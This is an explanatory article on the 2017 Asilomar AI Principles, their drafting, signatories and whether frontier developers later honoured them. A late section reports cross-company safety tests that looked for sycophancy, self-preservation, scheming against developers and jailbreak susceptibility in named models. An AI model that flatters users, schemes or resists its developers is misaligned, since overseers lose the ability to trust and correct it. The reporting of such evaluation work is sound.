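# The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and whether their signatories honored them

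## What are the Asilomar AI Principles and how were they written?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 statements about how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, wrote them with the attendees of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. It published them as an open letter that anyone could sign, and several thousand people did, including leaders of companies that now train the most capable AI systems.

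### The conference

Max Tegmark of MIT, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the DeepMind researcher Viktoriya Krakovna founded FLI in March 2014, according to Rappler, a Philippine news site. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, according to GeekWire. That year FLI held its first conference, in Puerto Rico, which led to two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons.

FLI held the sequel from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, where scientists had met in 1975 to agree on limits for their own research with recombinant DNA. Ariel Conn (2017), one of the local organisers, published the schedule and a list of well over a hundred attendees in *Beneficial AI 2017*. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI and Demis Hassabis from DeepMind. Musk, who helped pay for the event, sat on a panel about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all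 intellectual work. Other attendees came from such varied fields (they included the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, a Nobel-winning psychologist and a Hollywood actor) that agreement on anything specific was far from certain.

The organisers seem to have known this. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the meeting's purpose as finding the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist".

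### How the organisers arrived at 23

FLI's staff began drafting the principles before the conference. They read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled what they called "scores of opinions" about how society should manage the technology. They merged overlapping opinions where they could and reduced the collection to a draft list. Then they surveyed the people who were coming, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily in response.

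At Asilomar, small breakout groups went through the revised list. They proposed several new principles, reworded old ones, and produced competing versions of several principles. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version of each principle. A principle made the final list only if at least 90% of attendees supported it.

A threshold that high favors wording few people object to over wording many people like. In a vote of 150 people, 16 objectors can block a sentence, however much the other 134 like it. A deadline, a number or a named duty gives somebody a reason to object, while words like "commensurate" or "strict" draw few objections because each voter can interpret them differently. The disagreement even appears in the text of principle 19, which opens with the words "There being no consensus".

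This is an inference from the voting rule, but it fits what attendees remember. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman said that the usual reaction to a principle at the lunchtime discussions was "well of course this sounds good", and that the groups modified only some of the principles.

The rule also left room for more dissent than "90% support" suggests, because it applied to each principle separately. If every principle had only just passed, the average attendee would have rejected 2.3 of the 23, and it is arithmetically possible that nobody accepted the whole list. A signature, however, covers all 23 principles.

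### What the principles say

The text, as it stands in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), has three headings.

| Heading | Principle | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 1. Research Goal | The aim should be "beneficial intelligence", not "undirected intelligence". |
| | 2. Research Funding | Investment in AI should come with money for research on its beneficial use, in law, economics and ethics as well as computer science. |
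| | 3. Science-Policy Link | AI researchers and policy-makers should have a healthy exchange. |
| | 4. Research Culture | Researchers and developers should have a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency. |
| | 5. Race Avoidance | Teams that develop AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting" on their safety standards. |
| Ethics and values | 6. Safety | Systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate, and verifiably so where feasible. |
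| | 7. Failure Transparency | If a system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. |
| | 8. Judicial Transparency | A system involved in judicial decisions should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. |
| | 9. Responsibility | Designers and builders share responsibility for the moral implications of use and misuse. |
| | 10. Value Alignment | Highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that reliably match human values. |
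| | 11. Human Values | Systems should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. |
| | 12. Personal Privacy | People should have a right to see, manage and control data they generate. |
| | 13. Liberty and Privacy | AI applied to personal data must not unreasonably curtail liberty. |
| | 14. Shared Benefit | AI "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". |
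| | 15. Shared Prosperity | The prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". |
| | 16. Human Control | People should choose whether and how to hand decisions to AI systems. |
| | 17. Non-subversion | Power from control of highly advanced AI "should respect and improve, rather than subvert, the social and civic processes" that keep a society healthy. |
| | 18. AI Arms Race | "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided"; the sentence names no other kind of race. |
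| Longer-term issues | 19. Capability Caution | Strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI are unwise. |
| | 20. Importance | Advanced AI could change life on Earth profoundly and deserves planning to match. |
| | 21. Risks | Planning and mitigation must be in proportion to the expected impact of the risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones. |
| | 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | "Strict safety and control measures" must cover systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" where this could bring "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". |
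| | 23. Common Good | Any superintelligence "should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization". |

Nearly every principle uses "should", and only numbers 13, 21 and 22 use "must". Most principles don't specify who has to act. For example, one states that prosperity "should be shared", without specifying by whom. Number 5 is the exception, since it specifies what the teams that develop AI should do.

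### What numbers 5, 18 and 22 leave open

Principles 5 and 18 are easy to confuse because both are about races. Number 18 concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding on each attack. Number 5 concerns developers who skimp on safety to beat each other to a product. FLI's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) distinguishes the two in a footnote. FLI's title for number 18, "AI Arms Race", adds to the confusion because it does not use the word "weapons". Gizmodo's report on the list shortened the principle to the avoidance of "an AI arms race".

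Neither principle forbids fast development. In her article on Principle 5, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) assumed that companies have to compete to survive, and quoted Musk: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." Two laboratories could develop AI as fast as they liked and still comply, provided they worked together to keep speed from lowering safety standards.

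Principle 22 does not ban recursive self-improvement either. The term means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each gain helps to produce the next. Just before the conference, a workshop for FLI's grant recipients had a panel on whether such a process would take off quickly, slowly or not at all. The principle would place strict controls on systems designed to do this, which presupposes that someone may build them. Principle 23 also sets conditions on developing superintelligence without objecting to its development. The 2017 list contains no outright stops of the kind FLI later sought. In a 2023 open letter, FLI called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in a 2025 statement it called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

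The Asilomar AI Principles set up no body to monitor conduct, require no reports from signatories and attach no penalty to a breach. Gizmodo pointed out at once that developers could violate the recommendations and "face no consequences". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not claimed otherwise. In a passage reprinted in its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped that the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". When Conn asked the AI professor Susan Craw about principle 5, she thought it would be difficult to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle".

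### Dates and signature counts

FLI's page for the principles now shows 11 August 2017 as the publication date, seven months after the conference. The page gives no reason for it, and it cannot be when the list first appeared. GeekWire covered the published principles in January, and Rappler printed all 23 in February. Rappler's text matches the current one except for small points of punctuation, so the later date does not mark a revision. (Legislators have since copied the principles into a resolution, which LegiScan carries.)

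The signature counts differ because people kept signing. GeekWire reported more than 800 names in January. On 31 January CSER (2017), a research centre on existential risk, put the number at over 1,500, and Gizmodo soon afterwards reported nearly 2,300. The most recent total is 5,720, shown on the counter at the top of FLI's page. An older sentence further down the page still gives 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, or 3,542 together, which means about a third of the signatories counted then worked in the field.

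### Criticism in 2017

Bill Hibbard, who had written on AI safety and ethics and had attended the Puerto Rico conference, was not invited to Asilomar and refused to sign. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) argued that Principles 7 and 8, which cover the causes of harm and judicial decisions respectively, were much too narrow. He reasoned that advanced systems will act in ways too complex and subtle for people to notice, so the public can learn how these systems affect them only if developers disclose what every advanced system is for and how it works. Without that disclosure, people have to trust "technology elites" both to follow the principles and to decide what the ambiguous ones mean.

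Hibbard thought the principles left plenty to settle. He read Principles 14 and 15 as compatible with subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs to AI and enormous wealth for the owners of the systems. Principle 17 depends on how one defines a healthy society. Hibbard also anticipated the objection that openness would help malicious developers. He answered that data matters more than algorithms, and that governments could detect large AI projects by the computing power and electricity they use.

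Hibbard did not mention Principle 4, which calls for transparency, but only among researchers and developers, so his complaint on behalf of the public stands. It is probably the most practical of the early objections, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company is following a principle if they cannot see what it is doing.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, did sign. He valued the list as a "meta-analysis" of principles that other groups had already published, but he told Gizmodo that it set standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity". In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he explained that doctors, lawyers and architects must have training and a licence, so a professional code applies to a definite group, whereas anyone who can write code is in effect a programmer. This objection has more force against a code of conduct for everyone who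 works on AI than against promises by the heads of a few large laboratories, who are easy enough to identify.

Lin also disliked some of the wording. Principle 21 calls for efforts "commensurate" with expected impact, which could mean the probability of a disaster, the damage it would do, or the product of the two. These give very different answers when the probability is tiny and the harm is enormous. He said norms were "much better than nothing", but that relying on them as a primary line of defence would mean "a rough ride".

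Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the Future of Life Institute's organisers, responded to the criticism that the principles were vague. He told Gizmodo, of the phrase "beneficial intelligence", "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He cared more that developers think about the consequences of their tools at all. This is a fair defence of a text meant to start a conversation, but a weaker one for a text that people sign, because a phrase with many acceptable readings is very hard to violate. The institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* did invite civil disagreement, and it linked to articles on individual principles and to interviews with fifteen researchers, some of them openly critical.

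One of the fifteen was Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he said he had been "a little bit torn" about signing because of the wording and because the list did not rank the principles by importance. He agreed with principle 19 as a scientist, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger. He thought this distracted from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI. The principle gives no date or probability, and Weld was partly responding to the other participants, a number of whom he said held the view he objected to. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where the default is to prepare for the worst case. He argued that if AI turned out less capable than feared, the preparation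 would have done no harm. This does not fully answer Weld's concern that other problems needed attention sooner.

Weld's sharper criticism was that Principle 18, which calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, lacked "any operational form". Each side can say that it is only making its own weapons more accurate and that the race would end if the other side relaxed, so a race could be well under way without either side being clearly at fault.

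## Who signed, and what would count as keeping or breaking a principle?

Weld's complaint that Principle 18 lacked an "operational form" applies to most of the principles. Judging whether the signatories honored a principle requires first deciding whose conduct counts and what would be a breach.

### Ten signatories who mattered later

Most signatories have probably never had a say in how a company builds AI. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, an encyclopedia article, splits the 5,720 signatures into 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from everyone else. But a few signatories went on to lead or do senior research at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. All ten people in the table appear in a long selection of signatories' names that a Wired blog post reproduced in August 2018.

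| Signatory | Post in January 2017 | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | President of Y Combinator, a start-up investor; co-founder of OpenAI | Chief executive of OpenAI (2025) |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla; co-founder of OpenAI | Founded xAI in 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and research director of OpenAI | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 |
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind | Chief executive of Google DeepMind (2023) |
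| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind and researcher there | Chief AGI (artificial general intelligence) scientist at Google DeepMind (2023) |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder of DeepMind and its head of applied AI | Chief executive of Microsoft AI (2025) |
| Jeff Dean | Head of the Google Brain research team | Chief scientist of Google (2023) |
| Yann LeCun | Director of AI research at Facebook; professor at New York University | Left Meta, as Facebook is now called, in 2025 to found a start-up |
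| Ian Goodfellow | Research scientist at OpenAI | Joined DeepMind in 2022 |
| Anca Dragan | Assistant professor at Berkeley | Head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (2024) |

The 2017 jobs come from the biographies in Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), except for Dean's, since he is not on the conference's attendee list. Futurism's *Steves Unite*, a 2025 news article, gives the later jobs of Altman and Suleyman. Hassabis's later job appears beside his name on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction that he signed in 2023. The years in the last column matter because people in this field often change employers, so a job listed for 2022 or 2023 may not be their current one.

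The Wired selection doesn't include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft or Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic. It covers only part of the list, so they may still have signed. Amodei was at Asilomar. Conn's programme lists him on a panel about what research could improve the chances of a good outcome and, at the workshop beforehand, on a "red-team" panel about what could go wrong. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's communications director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, also attended, as did Larry Page, Eric Schmidt and Kent Walker from Google and its parent company. Attendees could vote on each principle, but doing so didn't make them signatories.

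A name on an open list also needs checking. The Future of Life Institute says it currently confirms signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review them. It marks a signature as verified only after direct contact with the person or a public declaration by them. For two of the ten, sources other than the Wired post confirm the signature. The encyclopedia article lists Musk among the notable signatories, and the Future of Life Institute quoted Dragan in January 2017 as one of the researchers who had signed.

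### What a personal signature says about a company

People signed the Asilomar principles under their own names, and a personal signature does not commit the signer's employer. The same is true of "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) describes it as a request that the US government help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Amodei signed it, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Zhao's signature did not make the request Meta's policy.

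The other letter urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed it. Anthropic did not, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the "most prominent holdout". Amodei publicly rejected accusations that Anthropic wanted to shield its business from competition. When companies sign a letter, observers read even a missing signature as a company's position. They can't read the Asilomar list this way, because only people signed it.

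So a chief executive's signature did not commit the company, but it is still evidence about the company. Principle 5 is about what teams developing AI should do. Someone who runs such a team and signs is stating, among other things, what his own team should do, and he has the power to make the team do it. A junior researcher's signature shows only what that researcher thinks. Prominent signatories also lend a text the authority of their jobs. The Center for AI Safety printed "CEO, OpenAI" next to Altman's name, so readers can reasonably draw some conclusion about OpenAI from his signature.

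If a signatory's responsibility follows him between jobs and grows with his control over his employer, it differs from case to case. Altman was running Y Combinator when he signed and became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, so OpenAI's later decisions are fair evidence about whether he acted on the principles. Hassabis ran DeepMind, but Google had owned it since 2014 and could overrule him, and his signature implies little about the rest of Google. LeCun directed research at Facebook but did not control what the company did with it. When Suleyman moved to Microsoft, his signature still applied to him but did not commit the company.

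xAI and Safe Superintelligence did not exist in 2017 and can't have agreed to anything. Musk and Sutskever, however, founded them after signing, and founders can write a purpose and a safety policy into a company before it has customers or many shareholders to object. This arguably ties the two companies to the principles more closely than Google, where no signatory had that freedom.

A signatory's successor does not inherit the commitment. Pachocki now has the post at OpenAI that Sutskever once held, but he answers for the Asilomar principles only if he signed them himself. A company can therefore lose its connection to the list when a signatory resigns, even if its policies stay the same. Anthropic has no confirmed signatory at its head, so its conduct is useful as a comparison but cannot show whether a signatory honored the principles.

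### Which principles somebody could break

FLI arranged the principles by subject. For judging conduct it is more useful to sort them by whether anyone in particular could violate them.

| What the principle does | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directs the conduct of people who build, fund or control AI | 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 17, 22, 23 | Number 2: money for AI should come with money for research on its beneficial use |
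| States a belief or a hope | 1, 3, 9, 14, 19, 20 | Number 9: designers and builders "are stakeholders" in the moral implications of their systems |
| Sets a requirement for nobody in particular | 4, 12, 15, 16, 18, 21 | Number 12: people should have a right to control the data they generate |

Some of these placements are debatable. The grammatical subject of number 17 is "power", but only the people who hold that power can respect or subvert civic processes, so the principle belongs in the top row. Number 12 could be a task for legislators, for companies that hold data, or for both. The same goes for number 21, on planning for risks, which is in the bottom row despite its firm wording. Number 20 combines a belief about how much AI could change with a request for planning. Another reader might well move three or four of the 23, but would leave number 5 where it is.

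The three principles that use "must" are hardly easier to enforce than the rest, because each also contains a word that somebody has to interpret: "unreasonably" in number 13, "commensurate" in number 21 and "strict" in number 22. A company accused of violating number 22 would presumably reply that its measures are strict, and the text doesn't define how strict they must be.

### The strict and the broad reading

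On the strict reading, a judge compares what a company did with the exact words of a principle and resolves any gap in the wording in the company's favor. This keeps critics from holding signatories to things they never signed. On the broad reading, the judge asks what the drafters and signatories said in 2017 that the principle was for, and whether the company's conduct served that purpose. A company then can't excuse itself with a loophole that no one in 2017 would have defended.

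A broad reading of a principle needs evidence from the time, or critics can read whatever they like into it. The Future of Life Institute published some of that evidence in signatories' comments on several of the principles. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, supported Principle 15, on shared prosperity, largely for safety reasons. He thought people were more likely to misuse AI, or use it irresponsibly, in a society with a lot of violence and inequality. If the purpose of sharing prosperity is to reduce that risk, anyone judging whether the principle was kept should look at inequality as well as average incomes.

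Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, saw Principle 18 as a response to an arms race already under way. He was worried about weapons that used "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians, so a government or contractor could not answer his objection by saying that its weapons have limited intelligence.

Two other signatories wanted the principles to cover more. Principle 10 covers "highly autonomous" systems, but Francesca Rossi of IBM thought human values mattered just as much in systems where a person makes the final decision. Principle 20 is about "advanced AI", but Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor, expected AI to cause profound change before it became advanced. These comments support reading the principles more broadly than they are worded, but only to the extent that other signatories agreed.

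It is hard to tell how far they did. Dragan, then a professor, is the only one of the ten people in the table of signatories who appears in the Future of Life Institute's published interviews with researchers. The series has no interview with Altman, Hassabis or Sutskever about what they took the principles to mean. Musk's remark about being crushed by competitors is the closest thing to an explanation from someone who later ran a frontier developer. The interviewees also disagreed, as Weld and Yampolskiy did over principle 19. A purpose should therefore count for more if several people stated it, or if the person being judged did, than if it appears in a single interview.

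### The four verdicts

Each reading can produce one of four verdicts. A principle is kept if there is positive evidence that the signatories' companies did what it asks, and no serious evidence that they did the opposite. An absence of scandals is not enough, since outsiders see only a small part of what these companies do. A principle is partly kept if a company complied for a while and then stopped, or if some companies complied and others didn't. It is broken if companies acted against it when they could have acted otherwise.

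The remaining verdict, untestable, can apply for two reasons. Either no conduct could contradict the words, or the words are clear enough but a company won't release the facts needed to test them, which was the situation Bill Hibbard worried about. The reason is worth recording because disclosure would solve only the second problem.

Some principles also apply only to particular kinds of AI. Number 22 covers only certain self-improving or self-replicating systems, and number 23 covers only superintelligence. A company that hasn't built such a system has neither kept nor broken the principle that covers it.

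### Number 5, worked through

The full text of Principle 5 is "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It requires teams to cooperate, and the purpose of cooperating is to avoid corner-cutting. This distinction affects what counts as a breach.

Suppose a developer releases three frontier models in two years. In that time it never tests a competitor's model or lets a competitor test its own, agrees to no common standard, and tells no other developer about dangerous failures it has found. On the strict reading, it would have broken principle 5. A developer would also break it by refusing, without a good reason, a competitor's proposal to test each other's models, agree on a common standard, or share information about dangerous failures. Because the principle includes the word "actively", a developer could not defend itself by pointing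 to its membership in an association whose members do nothing together.

However, cooperation takes at least two developers, and one whose competitors all refuse can only keep offering. It would be unfair to say that this developer broke the principle, but the industry as a whole could still be judged to have broken it even if that one company kept it.

The phrase "safety standards" is harder to apply, because there were hardly any for advanced AI in 2017, and a team can't cut corners on a standard that doesn't exist. Today many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. They also publish a system card with each new model, which reports its safety tests. An outsider can compare the two and look for tests that a developer promised in its framework but left out of the system card. This comparison is less useful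 when a company promises very little in its framework, because the company will rarely fall short of it.

On the broad reading, a developer breaches the principle if it lowers its safeguards because of a rival, but not merely by moving fast. For example, it might cut a two-month test to one week after hearing of a competitor's launch date, release a model before a promised safeguard was ready, or add an exception to its safety framework for cases where others are ahead.

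It is hard to show that a company shortened its testing because of competitors, since testing might also get shorter because the tools improved. The best evidence is a company's own statement that it acted in response to competitors, followed by internal messages and the testimony of people who were there. Timing alone is weak evidence, since frontier developers release models so often that almost any decision comes shortly before or after a rival's launch. Evidence that the principle was kept would include, for example, a company holding back a finished model until its tests are complete and losing customers as a result.

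The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. A developer that never talks to its competitors but always finishes its tests breaks Principle 5 on the strict reading and keeps it on the broad one. A developer that helps write a common standard and then skips half of it to launch first has at least partly kept the principle on the strict reading, but has plainly broken it on the broad one.

### Why number 14 can hardly fail

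Under Principle 14, AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". The principle is broken only if fewer people benefit than could have. Anyone can estimate how many people benefit, by counting users for instance, but how many could have benefited depends entirely on what "possible" means.

If "possible" means possible for a company that must pay for computing power and satisfy investors, the company can always reply that it reached as many people as it could afford to. No user count can refute this, because a low one is equally good evidence that *B\** was low. If "possible" means technically possible at any cost, every company broke the principle the first time it charged for anything, since a free service would have reached more people. Charging one cent and charging a thousand dollars would both be breaches, so finding a breach reveals nothing about how a company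 behaved.

The wording of principle 14 has other gaps. Someone who uses a free chatbot and loses her job to the same technology has received a benefit, and the principle includes no rule for subtracting the loss. It also sets no minimum size for the benefit. Its subject is "AI technologies", so even a proven shortfall would not identify who caused it. The fairest strict verdict is probably "untestable", because no amount of disclosure would fix these gaps in the wording.

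On the broad reading, a company can fail. If the purpose was the one Bengio gave for Principle 15, to make AI "beneficial for all" and so reduce the danger of misuse, a judge can ask whether the company took available steps to widen access and whether it narrowed access without a good reason. A developer that reserved a harmless and useful system for its richest customers would fail.

### Conduct that matches and conduct that follows

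Whether a company acted as the principles describe is a separate question from whether the principles caused it to do so, though people often confuse the two. A company might test its models for dangerous behaviour because a law requires it or because large customers ask for the results. Its conduct would match principle 6, on safety, even if it had never heard of Asilomar. Conversely, an employee might use principle 5 to win an argument about sharing a test with a competitor, at a company that otherwise ignores the list. The principle would then have had an effect, but the company could still be judged to have broken the principles overall.

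*Participants & Attendees* lists Viktoriya Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Pedro Ortega as research scientists in AI safety at DeepMind in January 2017, and Jan Leike as working there on long-term technical problems. Amodei, at OpenAI, had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on practical ways to make AI systems safe. Safety research that these companies did in 2018 or 2019 matches several of the principles, but they were already doing such research before the principles existed. Many people presumably signed because they already agreed with the principles, in which case their existing views explain both the signature and the conduct. Comparing a company's behaviour with the text shows whether the two match, but finding out whether the text had any influence also requires knowing what the company would have done without it. A comparison with non-signatories is one rough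 guide to that.

Futurism made this kind of mistake about FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause. It claimed that the letter "pretty much did nothing" and cited the release of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 as proof. The claim may be true, but the release doesn't prove it. A developer could have paused for six months in 2023 because of the letter and still released a new model two years later.

### Is a signature a promise?

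To promise is to tell someone that you will do something, in a way that entitles them to hold you to it. The wording of the principles gives little sign of a promise, since signatories never state what they will do. Apart from some research questions attached to number 2, the word "we" appears only in number 19, which says "we should avoid strong assumptions" about the limits of AI. The Future of Life Institute invited people to sign to "demonstrate your support", as people say of a cause or an opinion.

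The Future of Life Institute showed in 2018 that it could write a promise when it wanted one. It published a text on lethal autonomous weapons that it called a pledge, whose signatories declare that they will neither take part in nor support the development of such weapons. The Asilomar text contains no similar declaration.

Most signatories also could not have promised to carry out the principles. A retired teacher who signed had no way to ensure that the prosperity created by AI was, as the list says it should be, "shared broadly". For thousands of people, signing can only have meant that they liked the list, and one might think it must therefore have meant the same for everyone who signed.

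That last step is too quick, and the opposing argument begins by rejecting it. An outsider who signs the principles is only giving an opinion, but Hassabis and Altman worked in the industry, so people expected them to act on what they signed. They also benefited from signing, because it made them look responsible when the public knew little about their plans. Since they invited trust in this way, they owe the public at least an explanation when they act differently.

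Supporters of the principles also described them as an agreement. The CSER announcement called them "developed and agreed by AI leaders and scholars", and the Future of Life Institute recalled that the breakout groups had looked for "basic principles we could all agree on". But as far as the text shows, the Asilomar attendees agreed that the principles should be followed, not that they would follow them themselves.

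Some evidence suggests that prominent signatories pay attention to such differences. Musk signed the 2023 letter that asked for a pause. According to Futurism, neither he nor Altman nor Suleyman signed FLI's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but Altman has signed milder warnings about the risks. People who choose among texts this way probably noticed how little the 2017 list required of them. It is therefore less likely that they meant to bind themselves, and harder for them to claim that they signed without reading.

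Signing is better understood as publicly endorsing a standard, which is weaker than a promise but stronger than a passing opinion. A verdict of "broken" therefore means that a signatory's conduct went against a principle, not necessarily that he broke his word. Someone who has made a promise needs the other party to release him, whereas someone who has endorsed a standard can change his mind if he says so and gives his reasons. FLI's page has an address for people with concerns about how their signature appears. A name that has stayed on the list for nine years is weak evidence of continuing support, because most people forget what they sign. But a person who runs a frontier developer and is still listed has little ground to object when others cite his signature.

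## Did the companies cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety?

Some signatories' companies have actively cooperated on safety, as principle 5 asks. The most demanding promise came early, from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI adopted a Charter in 2018, the year after Asilomar. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and worried that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

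This clause goes further than principle 5, which accepts that developers compete and asks only that they not lower their safety standards to do so. A developer that has joined its rival no longer has a reason to rush. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and competitors rarely think highly of each other's safety. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", so it would keep competing until the clause applied.

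OpenAI cited the clause as a reason to trust the company. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause, together with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, and Euronews (2026) reported that they omitted the promise to step aside. The old Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company has withdrawn the promise or just stopped repeating it.

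Altman's writing from the same month suggests a reason for the change. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and wanted the technology shared so widely that nobody has the ring. Merging the efforts of two leading developers would work against that. This is a reasonable objection to the clause, but the clause was also a way to slow a race near its end, which wide distribution does not do.

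### Tests of each other's models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on safety research and common practices for the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members went beyond mere membership and agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which is the kind of active cooperation the principle describes. However, outsiders can't see what the members tell each other.

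In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, they looked for problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Both companies switched off some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

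Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were as well aligned as its own models, or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which showed some "concerning behavior", especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at deciding which conflicting instructions take priority, and usually aware of what they did not know. They did less well against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's trained-in safeguards. They did especially well on some tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers, and especially badly on others.

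These findings are fairly credible because some went against the interests of the company that reported them. Anthropic had a commercial reason to exaggerate the faults of OpenAI's models, yet it rated two of those models at least as highly as its own.

However, the companies tested models that were already public, so the results could improve later models but couldn't delay the launch of the ones tested. Anthropic did not yet have access to GPT-5 when it ran its tests. Earlier in August, Anthropic had also cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. Cooperating on safety during a commercial dispute roughly meets principle 5, and the dispute arguably makes the exercise more impressive.

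In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the same outside assessment, which the non-profit evaluator METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Musk's xAI did not take part, but this doesn't show that it refused.

### When the standard changes before the model does

Corner-cutting is harder to document than cooperation because companies announce their cooperation. One way to detect it is to compare a developer's conduct with its safety framework, but this fails if the developer has already rewritten the framework to allow that conduct.

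Anthropic reportedly fell short of one of its own safety commitments in 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework. It sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy, which Anthropic had updated on 14 May, still lacked part of the promised definition.

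Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which are tests meant to show that a model is approaching a threshold. It said the policy did not set these out in detail.

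This is a minor breach of principle 5, because Anthropic did apply the ASL-3 protections, there is no evidence that a competitor's plans caused the change, and no confirmed signatory leads Anthropic. But anyone who checked Claude Opus 4 only against the policy in force on its release date would have missed the broken promise. Obsolete found it by comparing versions of the policy. The change appeared in a document of tracked edits rather than in the main version history.

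### Exceptions for careless competitors

Several safety frameworks also state what a company may do if other developers are less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

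Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar exception, which required the company to admit the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. Google wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The argument for these clauses is about marginal risk. If anyone can already download an unprotected model that helps people make a weapon, guarding an equally capable model prevents little additional harm, and the developer still loses customers to the competitor. This argument is sound but incomplete, because it ignores that the least careful developer then sets the minimum standard for everyone else. OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards stronger than its competitor's, which limits how far it can weaken them, but it could still weaken them a lot if the competitor has almost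 none.

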